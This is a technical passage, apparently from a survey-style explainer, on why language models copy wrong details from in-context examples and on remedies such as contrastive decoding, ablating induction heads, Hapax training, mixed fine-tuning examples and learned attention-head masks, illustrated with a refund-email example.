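A fixed strength can harm steps that need no correction, so several methods vary it. AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, uses a larger strength where the predictions with and without the passage differ more. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, this avoided the harm to answers when the passage agreed with the model, but it also reduced the gain on contradictory passages from 7.8 points to 3.2.

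Other variants can also reduce the influence of the context. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) starts from the prediction without the passage and adds the passage's effect, multiplied by a weight. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) measures how much the predictions with and without the passage differ and how much confidence each one has. If they agree and the prediction without the passage has high confidence, the method uses that prediction.

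Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares the model's highest probability with the passage to its highest probability without it. If the probability is higher with the passage, the method strengthens the passage's influence, and otherwise it weakens it. On misleading passages, this raised accuracy from 4.5% to 33.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 1.0% to 15.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. On helpful passages, no model lost more than 4 points. However, on a standard set of questions with correct passages, Qwen's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

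Confidence is a poor indicator of copying, because three sample emails that agree on a wrong number are likely to make a model more confident. If "5", "14" and "7" were the only candidates in the first table, the top token would have a probability of 56% with the samples and 47% without them. The method would therefore strengthen the samples' influence and push "5" further ahead.

A simpler rule is to apply the contrast only to the refund term, and not to the greeting, apology or sign-off. This requires the software to know which part of the email the model is writing, as it can, for example, when the output follows a schema.

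### Cost and long outputs

Each comparison prompt requires an extra run of the model for every new token. According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), context-aware decoding takes twice as much computation as ordinary generation. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a more exact count, in which the second run takes less computation because it leaves out the context. Suppose the samples have 600 tokens, the request 100 and the new email 150. An ordinary run processes 850 tokens. A comparison without the samples adds 250, or 29%, while one with mismatched samples adds another 850. However, the samples are the same for every customer, so the software can process them once and reuse the stored results.

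With two comparison prompts, Lee and colleagues' method took 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation. Using a small second model adds much less computation, which O'Brien and Lewis estimate at 3.25% for their method. *Beyond Tokens* also describes a version that uses a smaller model's predictions to speed up decoding. All of these methods need the logits or probabilities from each run at every step.

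Long outputs cause a different problem. The software adds each chosen token to both prompts, so the two runs share more and more text. In *CorrSynth*, Kowshik, Divekar and Malik (2024) had a model write film reviews from prompts with three examples, and found that the difference between the two sets of logits shrank as the reviews grew. Their method lets each prompt produce its own text and compares the predictions from those separate runs. This helps produce a varied collection of reviews, but two separate emails would soon be at different points in their text, and the comparison would no longer isolate the word after "within".

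In the refund email, the shared text helps by making the run without samples more likely to continue in the shop's layout once the draft has the greeting and first label. But it also carries any mistake in the draft into that run. If the model has already promised the money in 5 days in the opening line, the logit of "5" without the samples might rise from 0.5 to 2.8 later in the email. At *b* = 0.3, "5" then scores 2.94 and "14" scores at most 2.27. The comparison can't remove the second "5", because by then the model can copy it from its own draft.

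Strong contrast can also change where the model stops. At the highest strength that Jiang and colleagues tried, Llama 3 8B kept writing after giving the right answer, while Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". They attribute this to the same arithmetic, which raises or lowers the score of the end-of-text token along with all the others. An email that stops before the refund term would pass a check for the wrong number, so the shop also has to check that each draft is complete.

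## What is lost when induction heads are switched off or trained away

Contrastive decoding adjusts the logits after attention heads have already copied the "5" into the draft. An engineer with access to the model's weights can instead switch off the induction heads, or train the model so that strong ones never develop. Both reduce copying, but researchers disagree about how much in-context learning the model loses, partly because copying an example's answer is correct in some tasks.

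### Finding induction heads

Researchers usually rank heads by a prefix-matching score, which comes from running the model on repeated random tokens. In K R T M K R T M, for example, an induction head at the second R should attend to the first T. The score is an average:

score = (attention on the right token, summed over the repeat) / (number of positions in the repeat)

A head that gives the right token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of its attention at three positions scores 0.7.

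In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) scored attention heads on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times, leaving out the most common and least common 4% of the vocabulary. About 3% of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. The score has no set cut-off, so researchers usually select a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring heads.

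The attention score also shows only where a head attends, not how it affects the output. Some heads attend to the right token and then make it less likely. In Hapax, the model trained without loss on predictable repetitions, six of the ten highest-scoring heads did this. Switching off such a head would make copying more likely, so an engineer should also test each head's effect on the output. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* does this by saving a head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserting it into a prompt without the repetition. If the right token becomes more likely, the head copies. In Llama 2 7B, this measure and the attention score had a correlation of 0.63, so the two rankings agree only partly.

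### Removing 1% of the heads

Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They switched off heads by replacing each head's output with its average over 500 long passages of general English. As a control, they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

Some of their tasks were artificial, so that the model had to rely on the examples. In one, the model labels a sequence of letters "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%:

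| Task and model | Unchanged | Top 1% of induction heads off | Random 1% off | Top 3% of induction heads off | Random 3% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama 3 8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

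In Llama 3 8B, 1% of the heads is only about ten. Without them, the model lost more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the letter task. The word-pair task was harder to disrupt, at least with ten examples. With five, removing the same heads lowered Llama's score by 11 points.

The damage was also large on ordinary classification tasks. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the targeted 1% of heads erased 63.8% of Llama's gain from examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the sentiment of film reviews, the loss was 113% of the gain, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, however, removing the targeted heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

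An attention head can have several functions, so Crosbie and Shutova also tested blocking only the induction pattern while leaving the heads on. For example, a head at the final colon could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. Blocking the pattern in 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3% in Llama and 72.1% in InternLM2, close to the results of switching the heads off. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing this pattern rather than the heads' other functions.

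In all of these tasks, however, the right answer is a label that usually appears in the examples. The model can learn only from the examples that the answer should be "Foo". Crosbie and Shutova found that, at the final colon, the strongest induction head in Llama attended mainly to the labels, especially the correct one. The head was helping the model choose which example's answer to copy. This is useful for classification, but the same behavior can produce the wrong "5" in the refund email.

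### Removing function vector heads instead

Yin and Steinhardt reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads in each of their 12 models, starting with either the strongest induction heads or the strongest function vector heads, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. They used 26 other tasks to identify the function vector heads, to keep the test fair.

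Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones, but Yin and Steinhardt suspected that some heads performed both functions, so they repeated the test without removing any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced few-shot accuracy considerably.

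Measuring the loss on ordinary text gave a different result. A model usually predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because it has more preceding text to use. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division in three newer models. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. Another grew from four layers to 36 during training as the researchers repeatedly duplicated its middle layers. The third ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads damaged few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the improvement in loss.

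The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, on both measures. Over a text of 4,096 tokens, the harm from switching off 9% of the heads leveled off early for function vector heads but kept growing for induction heads. A prompt with three short emails is therefore a mild test, and the same intervention could do more damage in a prompt with long documents.

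### Why the results differ

Yin and Steinhardt say their results differ from earlier ones because of the metric, overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size.

The conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the metric. They measured in-context learning by how much loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens, which mainly reflects how often phrases repeat in ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues used Hapax to show how much of that improvement comes from copying. Over all tokens, Hapax had a higher loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, so by this measure it had no in-context learning. When they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, Hapax improved slightly more than an ordinary model.

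But Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy with examples, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so the metric can't explain that conflict. Model size can't explain it either, because both of Crosbie and Shutova's models were larger than any of the other 12, and induction heads should matter less in larger models.

Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads is a better explanation when an intervention removes many heads than when it removes 1%, because more of the removed heads are then likely to be of both types. In the seven models where the two groups don't overlap, sparing the function vector heads doesn't change which heads are in the top 1% for induction. Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B weren't among the 12 models and may have more overlap. The test that blocked only the induction pattern is inconclusive, since function vector heads must also attend to the examples, and the block may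 have disabled some of them too.

The difference in tasks is therefore the most likely explanation. Crosbie and Shutova tested only classification, where the model can usually find its answer in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt used a broader mix, mostly from Todd and colleagues' suite. A direct test would run both sets of tasks on the same model with the same heads switched off. The Hapax results below support this explanation, because removing the incentive to copy badly damaged classification but not the model's ability to form plurals or past tenses.

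### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A model without its induction heads may still be able to repeat what an example says. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found separate heads that copy whole words or names. To identify them, it tested whether a head raises the probability of a word's second token before the model has written the first. The word "waxwing" might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head makes "ax" more likely before the model has written "w", the head is probably copying the whole word.

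In the four models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the strongest heads of each kind overlapped little, though a few heads seem to do both jobs. For example, one of the strongest token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B also attended to the ends of words, where models tend to store a word's meaning.

The researchers then gave the models a list of ten words and had them write a matching list. Without its main token-copying heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Removing its meaning-copying heads instead had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either removal, since it could use the other kind of head. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

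With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. It left out the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 8B did this with code, replacing a loop with a more compact expression meant to do the same thing.

This is close to the worst outcome for the refund email. The model would probably get the order number 48213 wrong, because it can't reconstruct the number from its meaning. It could still carry over the meaning of the refund period and promise the money "in about a week". Switching off token-copying heads would then have the same weakness as blocking word sequences, and could also damage the details that the model must copy exactly.

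### Spare induction heads

Switching off the best-known induction heads may not stop literal copying. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured the copying gain, which is how much lower the model's loss was on the repeat.

Five heads in GPT-2 Small meet the usual definition of an induction head. Freezing their outputs at their average values removed 60.8% of the copying gain. Wang then froze a group of 30 heads that included these five, which removed 94.7% of the gain. Freezing groups of 30 random heads, matched by layer, removed only 1.9%. Most of the other 25 heads had almost no effect when switched off individually, so a search that tests one head at a time would miss them.

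Wang identified the larger group from the model's weights alone. For every pair of heads, Wang calculated how closely the directions one head writes to match those the other reads from, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities. The method doesn't need examples of copying, but it doesn't select only copying heads. The group of 30 is about a fifth of the model's heads, and it includes two of the three heads that another well-known circuit uses to output people's names. In larger models, such a group can contain more than half of the heads in a layer.

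Wang also found a much smaller target, two directions in the residual stream. Deleting them throughout GPT-2 Small removed 92.3% of the copying gain but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which multiplies perplexity by about five. In Pythia 6.9B, the same method removed 89.5% of the gain and raised the loss by 8.6, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. A model this damaged couldn't write any email, so a small intervention is not necessarily selective.

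The way engineers build a model can also add spare induction heads. Kapl and colleagues grew a model from four layers by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, which also duplicated the induction heads in them. The 12 strongest induction heads in the resulting model all came from four original heads, and ten of the 12 came from two.

### Adding more copying to the training data

Training data also affects redundancy. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and inserted strings of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy before some of the natural texts. The chance of a text having such a string before it started at 50% and fell steadily to zero during training. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of both. All models of the same size used the same amount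 of training computation, so the strings replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers when the data included the strings, but at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads. On standard benchmarks, the best version with strings always scored within 0.3 points of the ordinary model. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, training on natural text alone gave clearly better results at 1 billion parameters. It also gave lower perplexity at every size, with 14.1 against 14.9 in the largest model.

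Sabry and Belz then switched off the strongest induction head in each layer and repeated the simpler tasks. The table shows the change in the few-shot score, with the change after removing random heads in brackets:

| Model size | Natural text only | With copied strings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1 billion | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

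Removing random heads produced a gain of 17%, which suggests that the results for the smallest model are noisy. Still, models trained with copied strings lost less at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the strings led more heads to learn copying, which left the model with backups. Copying would be harder to reduce in such a model, because removing a few heads would leave the others working. A head's high prefix-matching score also doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

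### Hapax: training without a reward for copying

Hapax avoids the problem of spare heads because its training doesn't reward developing them. It is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Şahin and colleagues trained both Hapax and an ordinary comparison model from scratch on the same 40 billion tokens. Each model had 1 billion parameters.

Training normally adjusts the weights to lower the loss on every token. For Hapax, the researchers left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same stretch of text. Suppose a training text contains "within 5 working days" twice. The second time, "5", "working" and "days" are left out of the loss, and "within" is left out only if it and the token before it also repeat an earlier pair. Hapax can still use these repeats to predict later tokens, but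 it isn't trained to predict them. This rule excluded 12.7 billion tokens, or 31.7% of the total.

The training reduced copying but did not eliminate it. When a string of 25 random tokens appeared twice, Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at completing the repeat. Its ten highest prefix-matching scores averaged 40%, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. Some induction-like heads may form almost automatically once earlier layers record which token came before. When the researchers gave an untrained model the output of one such layer from a partly trained model, the untrained model's highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 without any training of the later heads.

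But Hapax did worse on tasks that require copying. The two models differed significantly on 24 of 28 extractive tasks, and Hapax was worse on 23 of those. With five examples in the prompt, the ordinary model picked the first word from a list of five 95.6% of the time, while Hapax did so only 17.1% of the time, no better than chance. The ordinary model found a person's name in a news sentence 72.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for Hapax. The refund email depends on this kind of skill because the model has to find the order number and the "14" in the request.

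Performance on abstractive tasks held up much better. Of the 21 abstractive tasks with a significant difference, Hapax scored higher on 13, even though almost a third of the tokens had not counted in its training. Scores rose from 29.6% to 42.3% on capitals, from 54.6% to 78.8% on past tenses and from 62.0% to 77.1% on plurals. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn such tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying.

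These results are weaker evidence that Hapax is better at abstractive tasks overall. Some of the gains are too small to matter much in practice, such as a rise from 1.0% to 2.2% on antonyms. The 13 wins also include translation tasks. On the other 26 abstractive tasks, Hapax was significantly better on nine and significantly worse on eight. One of its largest losses was on the sentiment of film reviews, where accuracy fell from 64.1% to 15.8%.

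### When the answer is already in the examples

Sentiment counts as an abstractive task here because the review doesn't contain the word "positive" or "negative", but the examples usually do. The table shows how accuracy changed when Şahin and colleagues applied their control, in which no example has the correct answer:

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer not in examples | Hapax, answer not in examples |
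|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 64.1% | 15.8% | 2.8% | 35.4% |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| An athlete's sport | 22.0% | 27.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% |
| A musician's instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Capitalizing a whole word | 79.1% | 62.2% | 79.1% | 62.2% |

The control barely changed the results for capitals, because each country has a different one and the examples rarely contained the right answer. It greatly changed the results for tasks with few possible answers, such as news topics and instruments, where the ordinary model had apparently got most of its score by repeating labels. With the control, Hapax did better than the ordinary model on 24 of the 25 tasks with a significant difference, all except capitalizing a whole word.

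The sentiment task has only two labels, so the control's examples contain only the wrong one. The ordinary model's 2.8% therefore means that it almost never gave a label it hadn't seen, which is a serious copying problem. But a business that classifies reviews would include both labels in its examples, and the standard test is closer to that situation. On that test, Hapax scored far below the 50% it could get by choosing a label at random, so it must often have written something other than either label. Doing this task properly includes copying the labels, so a model that is reluctant to copy can't do it.

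The refund term lies between these cases. If the shop has only two terms, 5 and 14 days, and the samples include both, the model is in effect choosing between two labels. If the samples include only 5, the email is like the controlled test, and a model like Hapax might be less likely to repeat the 5, though it would still have to copy the 14 from the request.

### A stricter version of Hapax

Hapax can still learn something about copying from near-repetitions. The word "National" with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, so a repetition with different spacing still counts in the loss. Şahin and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which excluded tokens when the pair was similar to an earlier one. They measured similarity by the cosine between the tokens' starting vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The two versions of "National"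 have a cosine of 0.84, well above the threshold of 0.3. The stricter version excluded 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss.

The stricter version was 89% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens, but it also lost more of its other abilities. It did worse on 18 of the 24 abstractive tasks with a significant difference. Its accuracy was 0% on sentiment and 34.6% on plurals, compared with the ordinary model's 62.0% on plurals. Even when the examples excluded the correct answer, it did better on only 16 of 29 tasks.

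The exception was translation, where the stricter version beat both other models in seven of eight languages. The researchers think this is because words with the same meaning in different languages usually have a similarity below 0.3, so training still rewarded the model for predicting them. They deliberately set the threshold to remove more than near-copies, so part of the damage probably comes from losing useful training rather than from losing copying itself. A threshold between 0.3 and an exact match might work better.

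### Fine-tuning with similar and mixed examples

A shop that wants a model to write refund emails might fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. If it wants the finished model to use examples, it can include examples in the training prompts. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of these examples affects both copying and in-context learning.

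Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian. Each training prompt had up to five examples. In one version of the training, the examples were picked at random, and in another, software picked the ones most similar to the new sentence.

Models fine-tuned with random examples learned to ignore the examples. Their translation quality stayed almost the same even when the prompt contained a sentence very close to the one being translated. In those cases, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. They had lost much of their in-context learning, which an engineer who looked only at copying might mistake for an improvement.

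With similar examples, the models kept using them but did worse when nothing in the prompt resembled the new sentence. In two cases that Malu and colleagues print in full, the model copied an example's translation word for word. The model translated a sentence introducing a list of side effects from clinical trials into a Lithuanian statement that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. It translated a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into a Tamil statement that Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison had been set on fire. The example it copied in the Tamil case shared only the word "Iraq" with the new sentence.

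These are clear copying errors, but two cases don't show how common the problem is. Malu and colleagues also measured it with a stress test. They put a paraphrase of the new sentence among the examples and then shuffled all the translations so that none was next to the sentence it belonged to. A model that matches by similarity should use the translation now attached to the paraphrase. The copying score is the output's highest word overlap with any of the other translations. It was higher after training with similar examples, but the increase was mild and not consistent across real datasets. A model that ignores the examples and translates the new sentence well can also get a high score, because the paraphrase's correct translation is still among the others.

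The version that worked best mixed the two approaches:

- Half of the training prompts had random examples.
- A quarter had the most similar examples.
- A quarter had one example chosen with a preference for similar ones, and the rest at random.
- In about a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the new sentence with its correct translation replaced one example.

Models trained this way were among the best whether or not the prompt contained a close match, and their copying score fell during training. They translated both sentences above instead of copying, although the Tamil translation wrongly described the Iraq Study Group as journalists. The paraphrases helped mainly when a close match was available. Without the paraphrases, the method did no better than a simple mixture of random and similar examples.

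The improvement probably occurs because no single habit works for every training prompt. Copying an example is often nearly right when all the examples are similar, and ignoring them is safe when all are random. A mixed prompt rewards the model for checking which example fits. For refund emails, the shop should therefore avoid training prompts in which every sample has the same refund term as the correct answer. It could combine two card payments with one bank transfer, and vary which method the new customer used. Malu and colleagues used 50,000 training cases for translation and did not test long texts such as emails.

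## Finding and weakening the attention heads behind unwanted copying

The prefix-matching score can't distinguish heads that copy the wrong "5" from heads that copy the right order number. Researchers have therefore started to choose heads by how strongly each one favors a wrong answer from the prompt over the right one.

### False induction heads

In an early study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version of the task, the examples might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". With 40 wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with 40 correct ones. The model was copying the wrong labels and not just confused, since its preference for the particular wrong label in the examples doubled as the number of examples grew.

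They also converted the residual stream into logits after each layer, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples until about layer 13, then diverged. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Switching off the late feed-forward layers made almost no difference to accuracy with wrong examples.

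To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each head by how much more it attends to the labels of similar examples than to other labels. When the new item is "beet", for instance, a high-scoring head attends to the label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". They still picked heads by attention pattern, but they then measured how those heads affected the model's output. The top five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while sets of five random heads averaged about zero. They called these five heads "false induction heads".

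Switching off these five heads, about 1% of the total and chosen using only the toy task, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples across 14 datasets. Accuracy with right examples fell only slightly. But when only half of the examples were wrong, the gap shrank by 15.1%, and on one hate speech dataset it grew slightly. The half-wrong prompts are more like the refund email, whose samples are right for customers who paid by card.

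### When the strange examples are right

Examples that look wrong to a model can be what the user wants. Suppose the shop adds two days to every bank's refund term as a safety margin, so when a request lists 14 days, the email should give 16. The examples may be the only evidence of this rule, and a model that ignores them will write 14.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a similar rule, in which 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, so 3+3 should give 7. They traced the extra 1 in Gemma 2 9B to six heads in the later layers. Like false induction heads, these heads attend to the examples' answers, but they carry over the extra 1 instead of the answer itself. Each head contributes a different part of this change. For example, one makes the number just above the ordinary sum more likely, while another makes the ordinary sum less likely.

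With 16 examples, the model gave the unusual answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt about ordinary addition, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The same six heads also helped the model shift letters in a cipher and add numbers in base 8. Even with the heads intact, the model was bad at base 8, and made the necessary correction in only 16 and 14 cases out of 100 in the two harder kinds of problem. Without the heads, it never made the correction.

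Ye and colleagues warn that switching off false induction heads to make a model more truthful could damage abilities like these. This is an inference, because they removed the six heads they had identified, not the ones that Halawi and colleagues found. The inference is reasonable because both kinds of head retrieve how the examples differ from the model's usual answer. An engineer who removes such heads should test the model on at least one unusual but correct rule.

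### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models raise the score of any token that has appeared in the prompt, even if it is a random word and the prompt contains no matching phrase or similar example. They named this contextual entrainment. In one of their prompts, the word "Promotion" comes before a question about the color of mangoes, which makes "Promotion" a more likely answer.

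The table shows average logits in Llama 3.1 8B before and after they added different kinds of text to a factual question:

| Added text | Logit of the token from the added text | Logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A true statement of the same kind | 8.9 → 13.0 | 16.7 → 17.5 |
| An unrelated true statement | 3.1 → 8.0 | 16.7 → 15.5 |
| One random word | 3.2 → 7.2 | 16.7 → 15.5 |

A rise of 4 in a token's score makes it about 55 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores didn't change. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. But the right answer usually stayed well ahead, and statements of the same kind helped it. For example, when asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model favored words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russia and Russian, it favored "Spanish".

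In the refund email, entrainment can make "5" more likely wherever a number fits, even after a phrase that none of the samples contain, such as "you should have your money in". Varying the samples' wording wouldn't prevent this, because the "5" would still be in the prompt.

### Learning which heads to switch off

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads behind entrainment by training a mask, a set of switches for the model's attention heads. The model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure works as follows:

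1. Each head gets a gate that multiplies its output by 1 (on) or 0 (off). The gate has one adjustable number, and a higher number makes "on" more likely.
2. At each training step, the software adds random noise to these numbers and rounds each gate to on or off, so the search tries many combinations.
3. It runs the model on prompts that contain a distracting sentence and calculates a loss.
4. It adjusts the gates' numbers to lower the loss. Rounding gives no useful slope to follow, so the software uses the slope of the unrounded gate.
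5. At the end, it drops the noise and switches off the heads whose numbers are below zero.

In outline, the loss is:

loss = (logit of the copied answer − logit of the right answer) + λ × (share of heads switched off)

Suppose "5" has a logit of 3.4 and "14" has 2.3, so the first term is 1.1. Switching off ten heads changes the logits to 1.5 and 2.2, and the first term falls to −0.7. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so with λ = 1 the penalty for removing ten is only about 0.01, and the search would readily remove them. It would remove any head whose removal lowers the difference by more than about 0.001, even if the head is useful elsewhere, because the loss doesn't measure damage to other tasks.

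Because the gates train together, the search can also find spare heads that a test of one head at a time would miss.

For questions about capital cities, the search switched off 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows average logits on test questions that the search hadn't used:

| | All heads on, no distraction | All heads on, distraction | 36 heads off, no distraction | 36 heads off, distraction |
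|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 19.5 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Distracting answer | 8.8 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Difference | 10.8 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |

With the heads turned off, the distracting sentence raised the wrong capital's logit by only 0.1 instead of 4.2, which is strong evidence that these heads cause entrainment. It doesn't show that turning them off corrects errors, because the right answer ranked first on average in all four conditions, so there were few or no errors to correct.

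The search also doesn't find the same heads each time. In five reruns for capital cities, it switched off between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs had only 32–55% of their combined heads in common. This overlap is far above the 3–5% expected by chance, but low enough to suggest that switching off any of several different sets would have a similar effect. Niu and colleagues suggest that other heads can act as backups.

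Removing the 36 heads did limited damage in most of their tests. Average accuracy on ten MMLU subjects fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, and word translation with five examples fell from 85.4% to 84.8%. Accuracy changed more on other factual questions. For example, the model placed 54.5% of landmarks in the right country, down from 72.0%, while its accuracy on countries' languages rose from 37.0% to 60.3%. The researchers consider this measure unstable because some questions have several good answers, such as red or green for the color of apples. This explanation is less convincing for landmarks, since most are in only one country.

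### Specific masks and shared masks

The search found between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of question, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. If so, an engineer would need a new mask for every kind of answer in the refund email. But in their results, the heads found for capital cities worked almost as well on countries' largest cities as the heads found for that task, although they worked much less well on company headquarters.

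In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) looked for heads that work across tasks and measured copying of whole sentences. Their entrainment score is the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens when the sentence is already in the prompt, minus the average when it isn't. A score of 2.02 means that tokens become, on average, about 7.5 times as likely (e^2.02 ≈ 7.5).

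The new loss differs from the earlier one in two ways. The earlier loss kept rewarding the search for widening the right answer's lead, however large that lead already was, whereas the new loss gives less reward once the right answer is ahead. The new loss also penalizes a mask for changing the model's predictions on questions without a distracting sentence.

After training a mask for each of 16 kinds of question, they collected the heads that at least eight of the masks had switched off. These shared heads made up 2–4% of each model. The table shows averages for six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

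| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| The task's own heads | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

The task-specific masks eliminated nearly all of the entrainment but raised accuracy with the sentence by only 1.4 points. Masking the shared heads left about half of the entrainment but raised accuracy by 3.8 points, so an engineer who looked only at entrainment would choose the mask that improves accuracy less. Even with the shared heads masked, the models were 13 points less accurate than with no sentence and no mask.

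Switching off these heads lowered accuracy on questions without the sentence by 2.3 points on average, although Liu and Chu say in their summary that it doesn't hurt performance. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which has had no training to follow instructions, accuracy on these questions fell by 8.7 points, from 61.5% to 52.8%, compared with 4.6 points when random heads were removed. That model's accuracy with the sentence rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%. The summary's claim is more accurate for the instruction-tuned models, which kept nearly all of their accuracy and which a shop would probably use.

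Larger models repeat the prompt's sentences somewhat less. On statements of opinion, entrainment in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. This means each token in the statement became about 50 times as likely in the smallest model and 28 times as likely in the largest. But for false statements about the subject of the question, entrainment rose slightly with size.

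At the same time, larger models gave a bigger boost to related statements that weren't in the prompt. Liu and Chu interpret this as a shift from repeating tokens to picking up topic and style. A larger model might therefore be less likely to write "within 5 working days" and more likely to promise the money "in about a week". A mask trained only against the exact sentence may not prevent the paraphrase.

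### Training one mask on many tasks

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) describes training a single mask on a mixture of tasks instead of combining separate masks afterwards. The experiments used 19 kinds of relation, such as country and capital, object and color, or part and whole. Each distracting sentence was true but about something else, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is".

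They measured how much of the distraction's effect a mask reverses:

recovery = (difference after masking − difference before masking) / (difference without the distraction − difference before masking)

Here "difference" means the right answer's logit minus the distracting answer's. Suppose this difference is 5 without the distraction and 2 with it. A mask that brings the difference back to 5 has a recovery of 1, and one that raises it to 6.5 has a recovery of 1.5.

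The next table compares masks of different sizes in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often the model, with 80 heads turned off, ranked the right answer in its top three on a separate test without distractions. The unmodified model scored 82.9%.

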